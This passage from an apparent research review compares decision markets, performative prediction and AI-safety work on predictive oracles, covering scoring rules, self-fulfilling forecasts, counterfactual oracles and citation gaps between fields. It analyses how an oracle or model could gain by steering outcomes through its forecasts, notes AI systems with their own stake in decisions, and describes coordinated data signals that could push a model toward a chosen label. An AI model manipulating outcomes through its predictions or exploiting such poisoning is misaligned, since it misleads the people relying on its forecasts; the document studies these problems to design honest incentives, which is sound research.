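If the two outcomes are independent, the average penalty is exactly (q − p)². For a correct forecast of 20 per cent, the penalty is 0.04 if both patients live, −0.16 if one dies and 0.64 if both die, which averages zero when weighted by probability. A correct forecast of 90 per cent also averages zero, so the expert no longer gains by making deaths predictable. Single payments are noisy, but in the researchers' simulations the average was right even for very small samples.

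This method can also work without separation, as long as a correct forecast exists. Suppose the critic publishes the same forecast for two similar concerts and is penalised by the product of her errors. Her expected penalty is (f(p) − p)², which is 0.0056 at the 0.80 she previously favoured and zero only at the correct forecast, 0.70. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that an ordinary proper score almost never makes a correct forecast the best report, but their scores use one outcome at a time. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all have an expected penalty of zero, so the newspaper would have no reason to prefer a run or to prevent one.

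The same indifference is a weakness in the hospital example. An expert who correctly gives a 90 per cent risk without extra care, but falsely says that the care is deadly, has the same expected penalty as an honest one, zero, and the patients go without the care. To give her a reason to be honest about both treatments, the hospital must give each some chance of being used. It doesn't need to know those chances exactly, though it would if it divided the payments by them.

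Retraining is also unnecessary if every treatment has some chance of being given and the forecast affects the outcome only through the treatment. A sufficiently flexible model trained on enough records of both kinds of care learns the risks of 20 and 90 per cent in one round. It is then performatively stable, and it is also performatively optimal if its loss is this corrected error.

### What the principal has to supply

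The table compares the demands that the methods make on a principal who wants the best action and an honest forecast of its result.

| Method | Outcomes he must observe | What else he needs | Does the expert have a reason to point him to the best action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing experts | One | Two experts with the same knowledge who don't collude | Yes |
| Benefit plus bonus | One, and its value to him | Separation, and a lower limit on the gap between actions | Yes |
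| Corrected score | At least two for each action taken, under the same forecast | A correct forecast must exist | Only if every action has some chance |

A hospital with hundreds of similar patients can meet the requirements of the corrected score more easily than a company deciding on a single merger. The company's choice of method depends on whether it finds it easier to put a value on the result or to find two equally informed experts. If it can value the result, it could also pay one expert a share of the benefit for recommending an action and pay another the quadratic score for forecasting its result. Neither expert then has a reason to mislead the company, even if they know different things.

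Separation is also hard to establish in practice, as Boeken and colleagues acknowledge. Hudson's version also requires separation, because the experts' forecasts for a treatment must not change that treatment's results.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda on designing incentives, still describes basing real decisions on market-like mechanisms as a hard problem in general. According to the Manifund report, Hudson found a way to structure decision markets so that traders have no reason to steer the decision, but cut it from the paper for lack of space.

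All these payments also depend on the expert having no other interest in the decision. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* points out that random choice with scaled payments does not work for an agent with its own stake in the decision, such as an AI system that values approval for its own sake. Competition has the same limit. If A privately gained 2 whenever the hospital withheld extra care, she could claim that ordinary care had a 10 per cent risk, lose 1.28 to an honest B, and still gain 0.72 overall.

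## Results that the three literatures reached separately

Both repairs in the last section combine ideas from more than one literature. This works because the three communities often describe the same thing in different words.

| What the term describes | Decision markets | Performative prediction | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what makes the forecast | Expert or trader | Predictive model | Oracle |
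| How forecasts lead to outcomes | Decision rule, plus each action's chance of success | Distribution map | The answer's effect on the world |
| A forecast that is still right once public | Correct final price | Performatively stable model | Self-fulfilling prophecy, or fixed point |
| The forecast with the best expected score | The expert's best report | Performatively optimal model | The most rewarding answer |
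| Gaining by changing what happens | Manipulation | Steering | Manipulation |
| A source of evidence about unseen cases | Full support | Randomised predictions | Hidden answers |

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under a strictly proper score, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. This holds for a forecaster who can publish any probability for each event, but not for every machine-learning model. Suppose a model has to give the same forecast for two concerts, with response functions f(p) = 0.525 + 0.25p and, for the less popular band, f(p) = 0.225 + 0.25p. Retraining settles at a forecast of 0.50, the average outcome. This forecast is stable, but it is not a fixed point for either concert, because the true chances are 0.65 and 0.35.

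A response function depends on both the decision rule and each action's chance of success. If the principal takes action a with probability R(a) after reading the forecasts, and that action succeeds with probability q(a), the overall chance of success is the sum of R(a) × q(a) over all the actions. The principal chooses R, but only the expert knows q. For the two television shows under the max rule, the sum is 0.5 when the drama has the higher forecast and 0.25 when the quiz does.

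### A market without a correct price

Othman and Sandholm's trader who stays silent faces a response function of the kind the 1954 theorem excludes. In the advertising campaign example, the drama's chance of success drops from 0.9 to 0.2 when the price reaches 0.50, so the graph jumps across the line f(p) = p. Replacing 0.9 and 0.2 with 1 and 0 gives the Covid example, except at exactly p = 0.5.

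The match is exact for the missing forecast but only partial for the missing trade, because the trader refuses to trade only when the price is already at the threshold. If the market opened at 0.30, for example, she would buy until the price was just under 0.50.

Some jumps still leave a correct forecast. Suppose the channel preferred to back likely winners and advertised the show only if the price closed at 0.50 or above. The chance of success would then be 0.2 if the price closed below 0.50 and 0.9 otherwise, so both 0.2 and 0.9 would be correct prices. By a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, a response function that never falls as the forecast rises has a fixed point, however many jumps it has. A correct forecast can therefore fail to exist only if raising the forecast sometimes makes the event less likely.

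The channel could restore continuity by deciding partly at random. Suppose it always advertises at prices up to 0.40, never advertises at 0.60 or above, and reduces the probability steadily in between. A price of 0.511 is then correct, and at that price the channel advertises 44 per cent of the time. Trade also resumes. Starting from 0.50, the trader buys until the price is about 0.506, then stops because each purchase makes the campaign less likely and so lowers the value of the shares she already holds. If other informed traders follow, each considering only her own trade, the price approaches 0.511. But the show's chance is then only about 0.511, whereas it would be 0.9 if the channel were certain to advertise.

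*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules*, by Boeken and colleagues, cites both the 1954 papers, for the definition of a correct forecast, and Othman and Sandholm, for the adviser who recommends the worse show. Nobody seems to have published the connection with the silent trader.

### Why predictable outcomes pay more

Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest expert when the true probability is q. Chen et al. and Oesterheld et al. both start from a theorem that the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery published in 2007. It shows that every strictly proper score comes from a strictly convex function G, and that every such function gives a strictly proper score. For the quadratic score, G(q) is q² + (1 − q)², which is lowest at 0.5. Three problems that the literatures discovered separately all come from this curve.

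| Who gains from predictability | Less predictable case | More predictable case |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser choosing between shows | Drama, chance 0.50: G = 0.500 | Quiz, chance 0.25: G = 0.625 |
| Newspaper choosing between correct forecasts of a bank run | Chance 0.60: G = 0.520 | Chance 0.10 or 0.90: G = 0.820 |
| Critic raising her forecast from 0.70 to 0.80 | Chance 0.700: G = 0.580 | Chance 0.725: G = 0.601 |

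The match is exact for the adviser and the newspaper, because each picks the case with the higher G. The adviser loses nothing by lying, and the newspaper does not have to lie. The critic loses 0.011 by lying but still ends up with 0.590, compared with 0.580 if she is honest.

Convexity accounts for only part of what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. When the critic raises her forecast from 0.70 to 0.80, the audience's response lowers her expected squared error by 0.015. About 0.011 comes from the outcome becoming easier to predict. The other 0.004 comes from the true chance moving closer to the 0.80 she announced, which would help her even if all outcomes were equally predictable.

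Several authors have noticed parts of this pattern. Oesterheld and colleagues use the convexity of G to explain the preference for extreme fixed points. Boeken and colleagues use *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability that equals G with its sign reversed, to explain the adviser's choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* comes closest to joining the two explanations. It states that all strictly proper scores give higher rewards when the true probabilities are more extreme, which is true of symmetric scores but not of every asymmetric one. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, for example, G(q) is q², so an expert who correctly predicts certain failure receives a score of zero. Convexity guarantees only that the average of G at two different probabilities is higher than G at their average.

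A principal can't avoid the problem by making G a straight line, because the reward for knowledge also comes from G's curvature. Suppose an expert thinks an event has an even chance, but could find out through research whether the true chance is 0.1 or 0.9. Under the quadratic score, the research raises her expected payment from 0.50 to 0.82. If G were a straight line, the research wouldn't raise her expected payment at all. The corrected score and the competition between two experts both avoid the problem while still rewarding knowledge over ignorance.

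Another forecast can do better than a stable one only if some error remains at the fixed point. None remains in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, because they forecast a price, and a correct forecast of a price has no error. The same is true of the company in Armstrong and O'Rorke's simulation whose profit is 10.5 when the forecast is 10.5. Error does remain when a forecaster gives the probability of a full house, because the hall is then either full or not. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly note that researchers in machine learning do not assume that perfect prediction is possible, even when the prediction is kept private, so their stable models need not be optimal.

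### Evidence about cases that would go unseen

A company that always follows its forecasts never learns how the rejected investment would have done. A lender whose model gives identical applicants the same prediction never sees how they would have responded to a different one, and operators who publish every answer never see what happens when an answer is withheld. All three can get the missing information by making some of these choices at random.

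Survey statisticians had already studied how to use such evidence. Suppose a surveyor wants to know the total harvest of two farms but can visit only one. The farms have produced 90 and 50 tonnes, and he visits the larger with probability 0.75. If he divides the harvest he sees by the probability of that visit, his estimate is 120 tonnes after visiting the larger farm and 200 after visiting the smaller. The average of these estimates, weighted by probability, is 140 tonnes, the true total. His method is the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952.

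Chen and colleagues' payment rule is exactly the same formula, with investments in place of farms and the trader's expected score on each investment in place of the harvest. Published authors have recognised this match in substance. Chen and colleagues write that the decision maker has to implement an "unbiased estimator", and Boeken and colleagues call the method *inverse probability weighting*, its usual name in research on cause and effect.

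Statisticians often cap very large weights because they prefer a slightly biased estimate to a very erratic one. A company that pays traders can't safely do the same. Suppose it picks the better-looking investment 99 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent, but multiplies payments by at most 10 instead of 100. In the example of solar and wind energy, an honest trader now expects only 0.02 for correcting solar's chance of a profit. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company will almost certainly pick solar and she expects about 0.19, so the cap again gives her a reason to lie.

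The same division is standard in *bandit* problems, named after slot machines, in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) connect the two fields in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*. They simulate a decision market whose traders are learning programs, each with some of the information needed for the choice, and train them with decision scoring rules.

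Kehrenberg and colleagues compare performative prediction to a bandit problem in which every possible model is an action. The comparison is only partial, because a gambler learns nothing about one machine by playing another, whereas an organisation that deploys a model sees the resulting data as well as its own loss. For example, a critic who has published a forecast of 0.70 can use the same ticket sales to calculate how 0.80 would have scored if the audience had reacted in the same way.

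Researchers who estimate causal effects from records need *overlap*, meaning that each type of applicant must have some chance of receiving each of the predictions being compared. This is full support applied to predictions instead of actions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, in their work on learning from past predictions, note the parallel with testing a new decision policy on old records, where it helps to have recorded how likely each past decision was. They also show that a cutoff or a known straight-line relationship can sometimes replace overlap.

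The counterfactual oracle matches the decision market less closely. If the operators hide one answer in twenty regardless of its content, the oracle can't affect that probability, and dividing rewards by it would multiply them all by 20 without changing which answer is best. The company has to divide because its probabilities depend on the forecasts. Random investment also tests every action eventually, while hiding answers tests only what happens when nobody sees the forecast, which is why the oracle's 0.65 for the concert was too low once published. *Beyond Self-Resolution*, which treats the random draw as one of several interchangeable methods, comes close to making this comparison.

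Evidence about rare choices is hard to get in each field. A company needs higher stakes to get it, and *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that developers of machine-learning systems need very large amounts of training data.

### Dilution and cancellation

Competition makes forecasts more honest in Hardt and colleagues' model of firms, in Oesterheld and colleagues' market of small traders and in Hudson's contest between two experts. For the firms and the traders, the reason is the same. Let w be the share of the audience's reaction that depends on one forecaster. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster in the concert example who announces p overstates the true chance by

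0.25w (p − 0.50).

With two equal critics, w is 0.5 and each announces 0.74, overstating the chance by 0.03. The trader with half the weight in a market announces 0.734, overstating the chance by 0.029. The overstatement approaches zero as w does. Oesterheld and colleagues call their result analogous to the one about firms.

Hudson's experts keep all their influence on the outcome but are no longer rewarded for using it. Suppose the two critics, each with half the audience, receive their own quadratic score minus the other's. If both announce 0.70 and one then switches to 0.80, the chance of a full house rises to 0.7125. This makes the result easier to predict, but it helps both critics equally, so the benefit cancels. The critic who switched is now off by 0.0875 and her rival by only 0.0125, so she expects to lose 0.015. Two critics are therefore enough to make 0.70 stable here, although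 they would still exaggerate under ordinary competition.

Dilution and cancellation are therefore only analogous. Dilution needs many forecasters but no organiser, while cancellation works with two forecasters but needs a principal who pays both. The comparison with Hudson's experts does not seem to have been published.

Cancellation can also fail when influence is strong. Suppose two newspapers share the readers in the bank-run example, and both correctly announce 0.9. If one switches to 0.1, the average forecast falls to 0.5 and the true chance to 0.476, which is closer to 0.1 than to 0.9. The newspaper that switched expects to gain about 0.08, even though its original forecast was correct.

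Hudson's payment is mathematically closer to the one in a decision market, where a trader also receives her own score minus someone else's. In the decision market, this subtraction caused the problem, because it led the trader to look for the price that was most wrong. Hudson avoids this by assuming that the rival forecaster knows as much as the first and can also change her forecast.

### Differences that the shared mathematics hides

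The principal in a decision market knows part of the response function f and can change it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe random choice as a way of manipulating f. In their own setting, the principal neither knows f nor can alter it, and the best report is almost never honest. This difference is why decision markets can make honesty strictly optimal. In performative prediction, often nobody knows the distribution map in advance.

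The literatures also differ in what people react to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast a central economic forecast, which moves the whole economy, with a model that predicts separately for each person and may change that person's features as well as the outcome. A large population makes some solutions easier, such as a corrected score that needs two similar cases. But it also means that the people in the data may react differently from everyone else, a problem that a single forecast doesn't have.

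In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) use the example of an app whose predictions affect both its existing users and potential new ones. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. The model then looks accurate on the developers' data but fails for new users. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on such errors and find a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

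Another difference is whether the forecaster chooses her report or training shapes it. Most results on decision markets assume a rational expert who picks the report with the highest expected payment, whereas retraining only fits a model to the latest data. But rational experts can still report different forecasts. Suppose the audience never sees the critic's forecast but reacts to a rival's reliable guess of it. Her forecast is then correlated with the outcome but doesn't cause it. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, an expert who considers only what her report causes can settle only on a fixed point, here 0.70. One who treats her choice as evidence about the outcome would announce 0.80.

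The deepest disagreement is about whether the optimal forecast is desirable. Kehrenberg and colleagues say the performative optimum is typically more desirable than a stable model because its loss is lower. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) reports that most papers in the field have nevertheless pursued stability, and notes that optimality requires much stricter conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues want honest forecasts and see the optimum as the problem. They say they are, to their knowledge, the first to connect performative stability with honesty. They also acknowledge that some optima in performative prediction look manipulative, for example in recommendation systems.

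This difference affects which remedies are acceptable. Perdomo and colleagues showed that developers can bring stable and optimal models closer together by *regularisation*, which adds a penalty to the loss. Suppose we add (p − 0.50)² to the critic's loss to discourage extreme forecasts. Her stable forecast falls from 0.70 to about 0.586 and her optimal one from 0.80 to 0.60, which narrows the gap from 0.10 to 0.014. But the chance of a full house is about 0.67 after either announcement, so both forecasts are roughly 8 percentage points too low. Oesterheld and colleagues reject regularisation for this reason. It makes a proper score improper even when forecasts have no influence. For example, an expert who believes that the chance of rain is 0.6 would report 0.55.

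## Who cited whom, and which ideas did not cross

Researchers in the three fields reached several of these results without building on one another's work, and their reference lists show where the connections are missing. A *citation gap* occurs when a later work on the same problem doesn't cite a relevant earlier result. A gap doesn't prove that the authors were unaware of the result, since they may have seen no need to mention it.

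The table shows which of seven works cite the 1954 papers by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon, and which cite research from each of the three fields.

| Work | Version | 1954 papers | Decision markets | Performative prediction | AI oracles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Journal article, June 2014 | No | Yes | Too early | No |
| Perdomo and colleagues | Fourth version of the 2020 preprint, 2021 | No | No | Founding paper | No |
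| Hardt and Mendler-Dünner | Revised preprint, with references up to 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | Second version of the 2023 preprint | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Joint Scoring Rules* | Preprint, 31 December 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perdomo | Preprint, 18 March 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* | Conference paper, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None in its related-work section |

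The seven works are a small sample, chosen because they state main results or connect fields. They don't include the early oracle papers, so the table shows who cited the oracle literature but not what its authors had read. Reference lists also change between versions, and authors may cite a work that had no influence on them.

### How the fields found their ancestors

Othman and Sandholm's 2010 paper and the 2014 article by Chen and colleagues cite none of the 1950s work on public predictions. Chen and her co-authors did cite work from economics journals, including Kent Osband's 1989 article on incentives for forecasters. It appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy*, which had also published Grunberg and Modigliani.

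Othman and Sandholm also contrast markets that act as "engines" with markets that act as "cameras". The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had used the same metaphor in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, a book about financial models that shape the markets they describe, but Othman and Sandholm don't cite it. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt echoed the book's title in their 2024 paper on an experiment with search results. The metaphor is natural enough that two groups could have chosen it independently.

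Perdomo and colleagues, who founded the field of performative prediction, took the word "performative" from the social sciences. They cite a collection that MacKenzie co-edited and an article by the sociologist Kieran Healy. They also cite a 1941 paper by Shizuo Kakutani that generalises Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but cite neither of the 1954 papers that had applied Brouwer's theorem to forecasts.

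Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, two of the four founders, filled this gap in their survey. They begin with Morgenstern, name the 1954 result the "GMS theorem" after Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, and remark that this economic work "was lost on the development of statistics and machine learning". By 2025, Perdomo was presenting his own results as an answer to Morgenstern and Simon, with a title inspired by Grunberg and Modigliani's.

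In the safety literature, a 2023 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues uses Brouwer's theorem to show that a correct forecast exists when the response function is continuous. Two papers from 1954 made the same argument, but neither the 2023 paper nor Hudson's preprint cites them. Boeken and colleagues connected the two lines of work in 2025, citing the 1954 papers and the 2023 paper in one sentence as ways of understanding a correct forecast as a fixed point.

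The fields also cite different philosophers, and neither side cites the other's. Perdomo and the survey cite Roger Buck's 1963 article on "reflexive predictions". Oesterheld and colleagues cite Hilary Greaves, who in 2013 compared theories of rational belief using cases in which the facts depend on what someone believes.

### Links made by a few people

Vincent Conitzer was an early link between decision markets and later work on AI. In 2009 he, Peng Shi and Mingyu Guo studied prediction markets whose participants can also affect the event they are betting on. For example, an employee who has bet that a product will be late might delay it. The three researchers designed payments that encourage only actions that help the organiser. Chen and colleagues describe these payments as similar in spirit to their own method for rewarding recommendations. In Chen and colleagues' model, however, experts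 can affect the future only by influencing the decision maker.

In 2020 Conitzer wrote two papers with Caspar Oesterheld, one on decision scoring rules and one on contracts for experts. In 2023 Oesterheld was first author, with Treutlein, of the paper on honest performative predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues cite the 2009 paper but point out that its participants influence the event by acting after they forecast, whereas a public forecast influences it by itself.

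Treutlein and Hudson did most of their work on the 2023 paper in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, where their mentor was Evan Hubinger. They also wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* with him. In the 2023 paper's acknowledgements, the authors thank Alexander Pan and Bastian Stern for pointing them to related literature, without naming the works. They also thank Meena Jagadeesan, who co-wrote *Performative Power*, for discussions and feedback, so personal contact helped to connect the fields.

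The contact did not lead to citations in both directions. In their revised survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite Pan and Jagadeesan's later paper on feedback loops in language models. They don't cite the 2023 paper on honest forecasts, although they base much of the survey on joint work with Jagadeesan and other colleagues.

Oesterheld and colleagues compare the fields in their 2023 paper. They suggest that more specific models of the response function, like those in decision-market research, could lead to stronger results in their own setting too. They also report finding no earlier work on whether an oracle would have any incentive to forecast correctly.

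Hudson's short history in *Joint Scoring Rules* traces concern about oracles that affect outcomes to Armstrong and O'Rorke in 2017, and says the founders of performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues, formulated it more rigorously in 2020. Perdomo and colleagues cite no work on oracles, so this chronology is not evidence that the earlier work influenced theirs. They place their paper among research on data that changes, on people who game classifiers, and on cause and effect.

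Boeken and colleagues connect more of the earlier work than the other authors do, but they also miss some of it. They write that, to their knowledge, existing research on scoring rules for performative forecasts covers only specific decision problems. However, Chan's 2022 paper was about such scoring rules and involved no decision maker. Oesterheld and colleagues had also studied them without one. Boeken and colleagues cite the Oesterheld paper just before making their claim, but only for its analysis of when correct forecasts exist.

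### Forecasts for each action

Hanson's proposal to ask for a separate forecast for each action has spread widely, but later authors don't always credit him for it. Chen and colleagues cite his 1999 article, while Hudson credits Othman and Sandholm with first treating the use of such forecasts as a decision problem, and cites Hanson only for a 2003 paper on market design.

Hudson also gave the idea a new purpose, stopping a forecast from affecting its own outcome. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge Hudson's point in a footnote and work out when it holds.

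They also had to translate the older terminology, splitting what Othman and Sandholm called "quasi-strictly proper" into two properties. A score is "observationally strictly proper" if the forecaster does best only by telling the truth about actions the principal might take, and "counterfactually proper" if she gains nothing by lying about the others. Naming the properties separately let them show that a score sometimes has neither.

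### Scores divided by probabilities

The method of dividing a trader's score by the probability of the chosen action appeared in 2011. It had reached the safety literature by 2023, but Oesterheld and colleagues did not use it, because their principal cannot control the response function.

Hudson considered the method and rejected it because a person may be unable to commit to taking a terrible action at random, which was also the main objection the method's inventors raised. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probability with which they will choose each action. Suppose a manager thinks she has a 2 per cent chance of choosing the worse of two projects, but the true chance is 1 per cent. She would multiply the payments on that project by 50 instead of 100, so traders would have only half the intended incentive to forecast it accurately. If her error also varied with the forecasts,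 traders could again gain by influencing her choice.

None of the three performative-prediction works in the table cites the method. These researchers needed it less, because a company that trains a model has no trader to pay, and they could also get the same weights from closer fields. Perdomo and colleagues noted that every performative prediction problem can be treated as a bandit problem, where dividing by probabilities is standard. They decided against this approach because such a general framework would hide much of what makes performativity interesting and manageable.

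### Stability and optimality

The distinction between stable and optimal models crossed in the opposite direction, from machine learning to scoring rules, within three years. Oesterheld and colleagues renamed the two concepts and also adapted the 2020 theorem that limits the distance between a stable model and an optimal one. Their adaptation made a new result possible.

The original theorem uses worst-case values over the whole range of possible models, while Oesterheld and colleagues use values at the forecast the expert actually makes. Under the exponential rule with K = 25, the ratio of the expert's shares to the rate at which she must buy more to move the price is always 1/25, which keeps her misstatement small.

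A worst-case calculation would make the same rule look useless. It would divide the largest number of shares she could own, about 72 billion at a price of 1, by the slowest rate of buying, 25 at a price of 0. The result is a limit of nearly three billion, which does not constrain a forecast that must lie between 0 and 1. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that no scoring rule can make the worst-case ratio arbitrarily small.

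Fewer ideas have passed back to machine learning. Perdomo cites the 2023 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues as one of seven works on finding stable models, but does not discuss its results on incentives for dishonest forecasts. He also uses the defining property of a proper score to prove that sufficiently accurate forecasts are stable. Oesterheld and colleagues had already used this property to show that stable forecasts and fixed points coincide. Perdomo's version also covers forecasters who randomise.

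### Choosing between correct forecasts

Safety researchers have paid particular attention to the possibility that several different forecasts would each prove correct if made, and that some would do great harm. The intern in Demski's 2019 parable raises this possibility. Oesterheld and colleagues write that an oracle should ideally not think about influencing the world at all or, failing that, should choose good fixed points over bad ones. Perdomo and colleagues avoid the question in their main theorem by assuming a response weak enough to leave only one stable model.

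Hardt and Mendler-Dünner come close to the same concern when they compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Their references include Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury's 1993 model of hiring, in which employers' beliefs about a group of workers can be self-fulfilling. If employers expect the group to be unskilled, its members have little reason to train. A more favourable belief could also prove correct, just as different forecasts of a bank run can.

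The newer papers also drew this worry from medicine. Hudson lists a 2022 article by Maria De-Arteaga and Jonathan Elmer on self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, the patients die and the model appears accurate. Boeken and colleagues cite van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025), rather than the oracle literature, for the point that a correct forecast may be harmful. They make a separate forecast for each treatment, so they don't have to choose between correct forecasts when separation holds, because each treatment then has only one.

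### Measuring influence

The safety literature cites the 2022 paper that introduced performative power, a measure of how far a firm can change its users' behaviour, but does not use the measure. Oesterheld and colleagues compare their result on small traders with a theorem from that paper, and Hudson mentions the paper among the work that followed the founding of the field.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that testing one action gives only a lower limit on a firm's power, because some other action might have a larger effect. The exponential scoring rule requires an upper limit on the expert's influence, because the principal needs it to choose K. Suppose the critic lowers her forecast from 0.70 to 0.60 and the chance of a full house falls from 0.70 to 0.675. The principal learns that the chance can move by at least a quarter of the change in her forecast, but the audience might respond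 much more strongly to a change from 0.90 to 1. Experiments of this kind could therefore reveal that an oracle has dangerous influence but couldn't rule it out.

The survey also covers influence in the other direction, when people coordinate to change a firm's predictions. Music fans, for instance, can rearrange their playlists so that a streaming service recommends a less popular artist. In 2023, Hardt and others proved a theorem about groups whose members add an unusual signal to their data, along with the label they want the firm's model to learn. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the population and the signal occurs naturally in one case in 100,000, an ideal classifier will give the desired label to at least 99.9 per cent of cases with the signal. Neither Perdomo's 2025 paper nor Hudson's preprint cites this work, although people could presumably use the same tactic on an oracle trained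 on public data.

### Hidden answers

The counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, has stayed mostly within the safety literature. Hudson cites the 2017 paper that proposed it, as do Oesterheld and colleagues. None of the three performative-prediction works cites that paper, although Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt used a similar control in 2024 when they left randomly chosen search pages unchanged.

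A hidden answer is what Grunberg and Modigliani called a private prediction. The safety papers in the table cite the oracle version of this idea but not the 1954 papers, while Perdomo's paper and the survey do the reverse.

Combining Grunberg and Modigliani's result with Armstrong and O'Rorke's simulation would have been useful. Grunberg and Modigliani showed how a forecaster who knows the public's response can turn a private prediction into a correct public one. In the simulation, the correct public forecast is always 1.75 times what the company would earn with no forecast, so if a counterfactual oracle predicts a profit of 6, its operators should publish 10.5.

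The operators must know how the public responds to forecasts to find the factor of 1.75. Suppose they always publish the oracle's figure and see that companies expected to earn x then earn 1.3x. The profit after a published forecast of p could be 0.7x + 0.6p, as in the simulation, but x + 0.3p would fit the records equally well. Under the second response, the correct forecast for the same company would be about 8.6 instead of 10.5. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang analysed this problem in 2022 with lenders in mind, and randomly varying the published forecasts would solve it here too. Nobody seems to have put these three results together.

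During the Covid pandemic, Johannes Bracher and others, whose work Boeken and colleagues cite, tried a simpler way to limit their forecasts' influence. They predicted only the near future, before new public-health measures could have much effect. This keeps a forecast accurate but leaves little time to act on a warning.

### Why the gaps arose

Differences in vocabulary made relevant work hard to find. Chen and colleagues' keywords included "market design", "information elicitation" and "scoring rules", while Perdomo and colleagues wrote about retraining and distribution shift. A search for one set of terms would probably have missed the other paper. Treutlein and Hudson's blog post had "fixed points" in its title, but the paper that grew out of it had "performative predictions" instead, which may have helped Perdomo find it.

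Shared vocabulary did not always lead to citation, however. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's 2020 paper on auto-induced distributional shift has the machine-learning term for changing data, "distributional shift", in its title, and it describes a system that causes such changes itself. Neither the 2021 version of the founding paper nor the survey cites it.

Separate conferences and journals only partly explain the missing citations. Chen et al. and Perdomo et al. both cite papers from the same conference on economics and computation, which changed its name in the years between. The founding paper and the survey also cite an article on fairness in the labour market that Yiling Chen co-wrote. Perdomo wrote his 2025 paper at Harvard, where three of the 2014 article's four authors worked when that article appeared.

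Safety researchers often publish on internet forums, so academics may have missed some of their ideas. Oesterheld and colleagues cite two forum posts, one by Armstrong and one by Demski, while the survey cites none. But the 2017 oracle paper and Krueger and colleagues' study were available as preprints, and the survey doesn't cite those either.

Differences in what each field wanted to know seem to best explain the missing citations. Decision-market researchers needed to pay self-interested experts, and people who train models usually don't. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most work on performative prediction is about minimising a given loss, whereas they ask which score would make a forecaster honest. Safety researchers had reason to read both literatures because they worried that a trained system might behave like a self-interested expert.

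This explanation accounts less well for the missing citations to the 1954 papers. Oesterheld and colleagues ask when a correct public forecast exists, the same question Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon asked. The proof takes one line given Brouwer's theorem, so they could easily have rediscovered the result without looking for its history. Missing the distinction between private and public predictions mattered more, because it leads directly to a way of correcting the counterfactual oracle's published forecasts.
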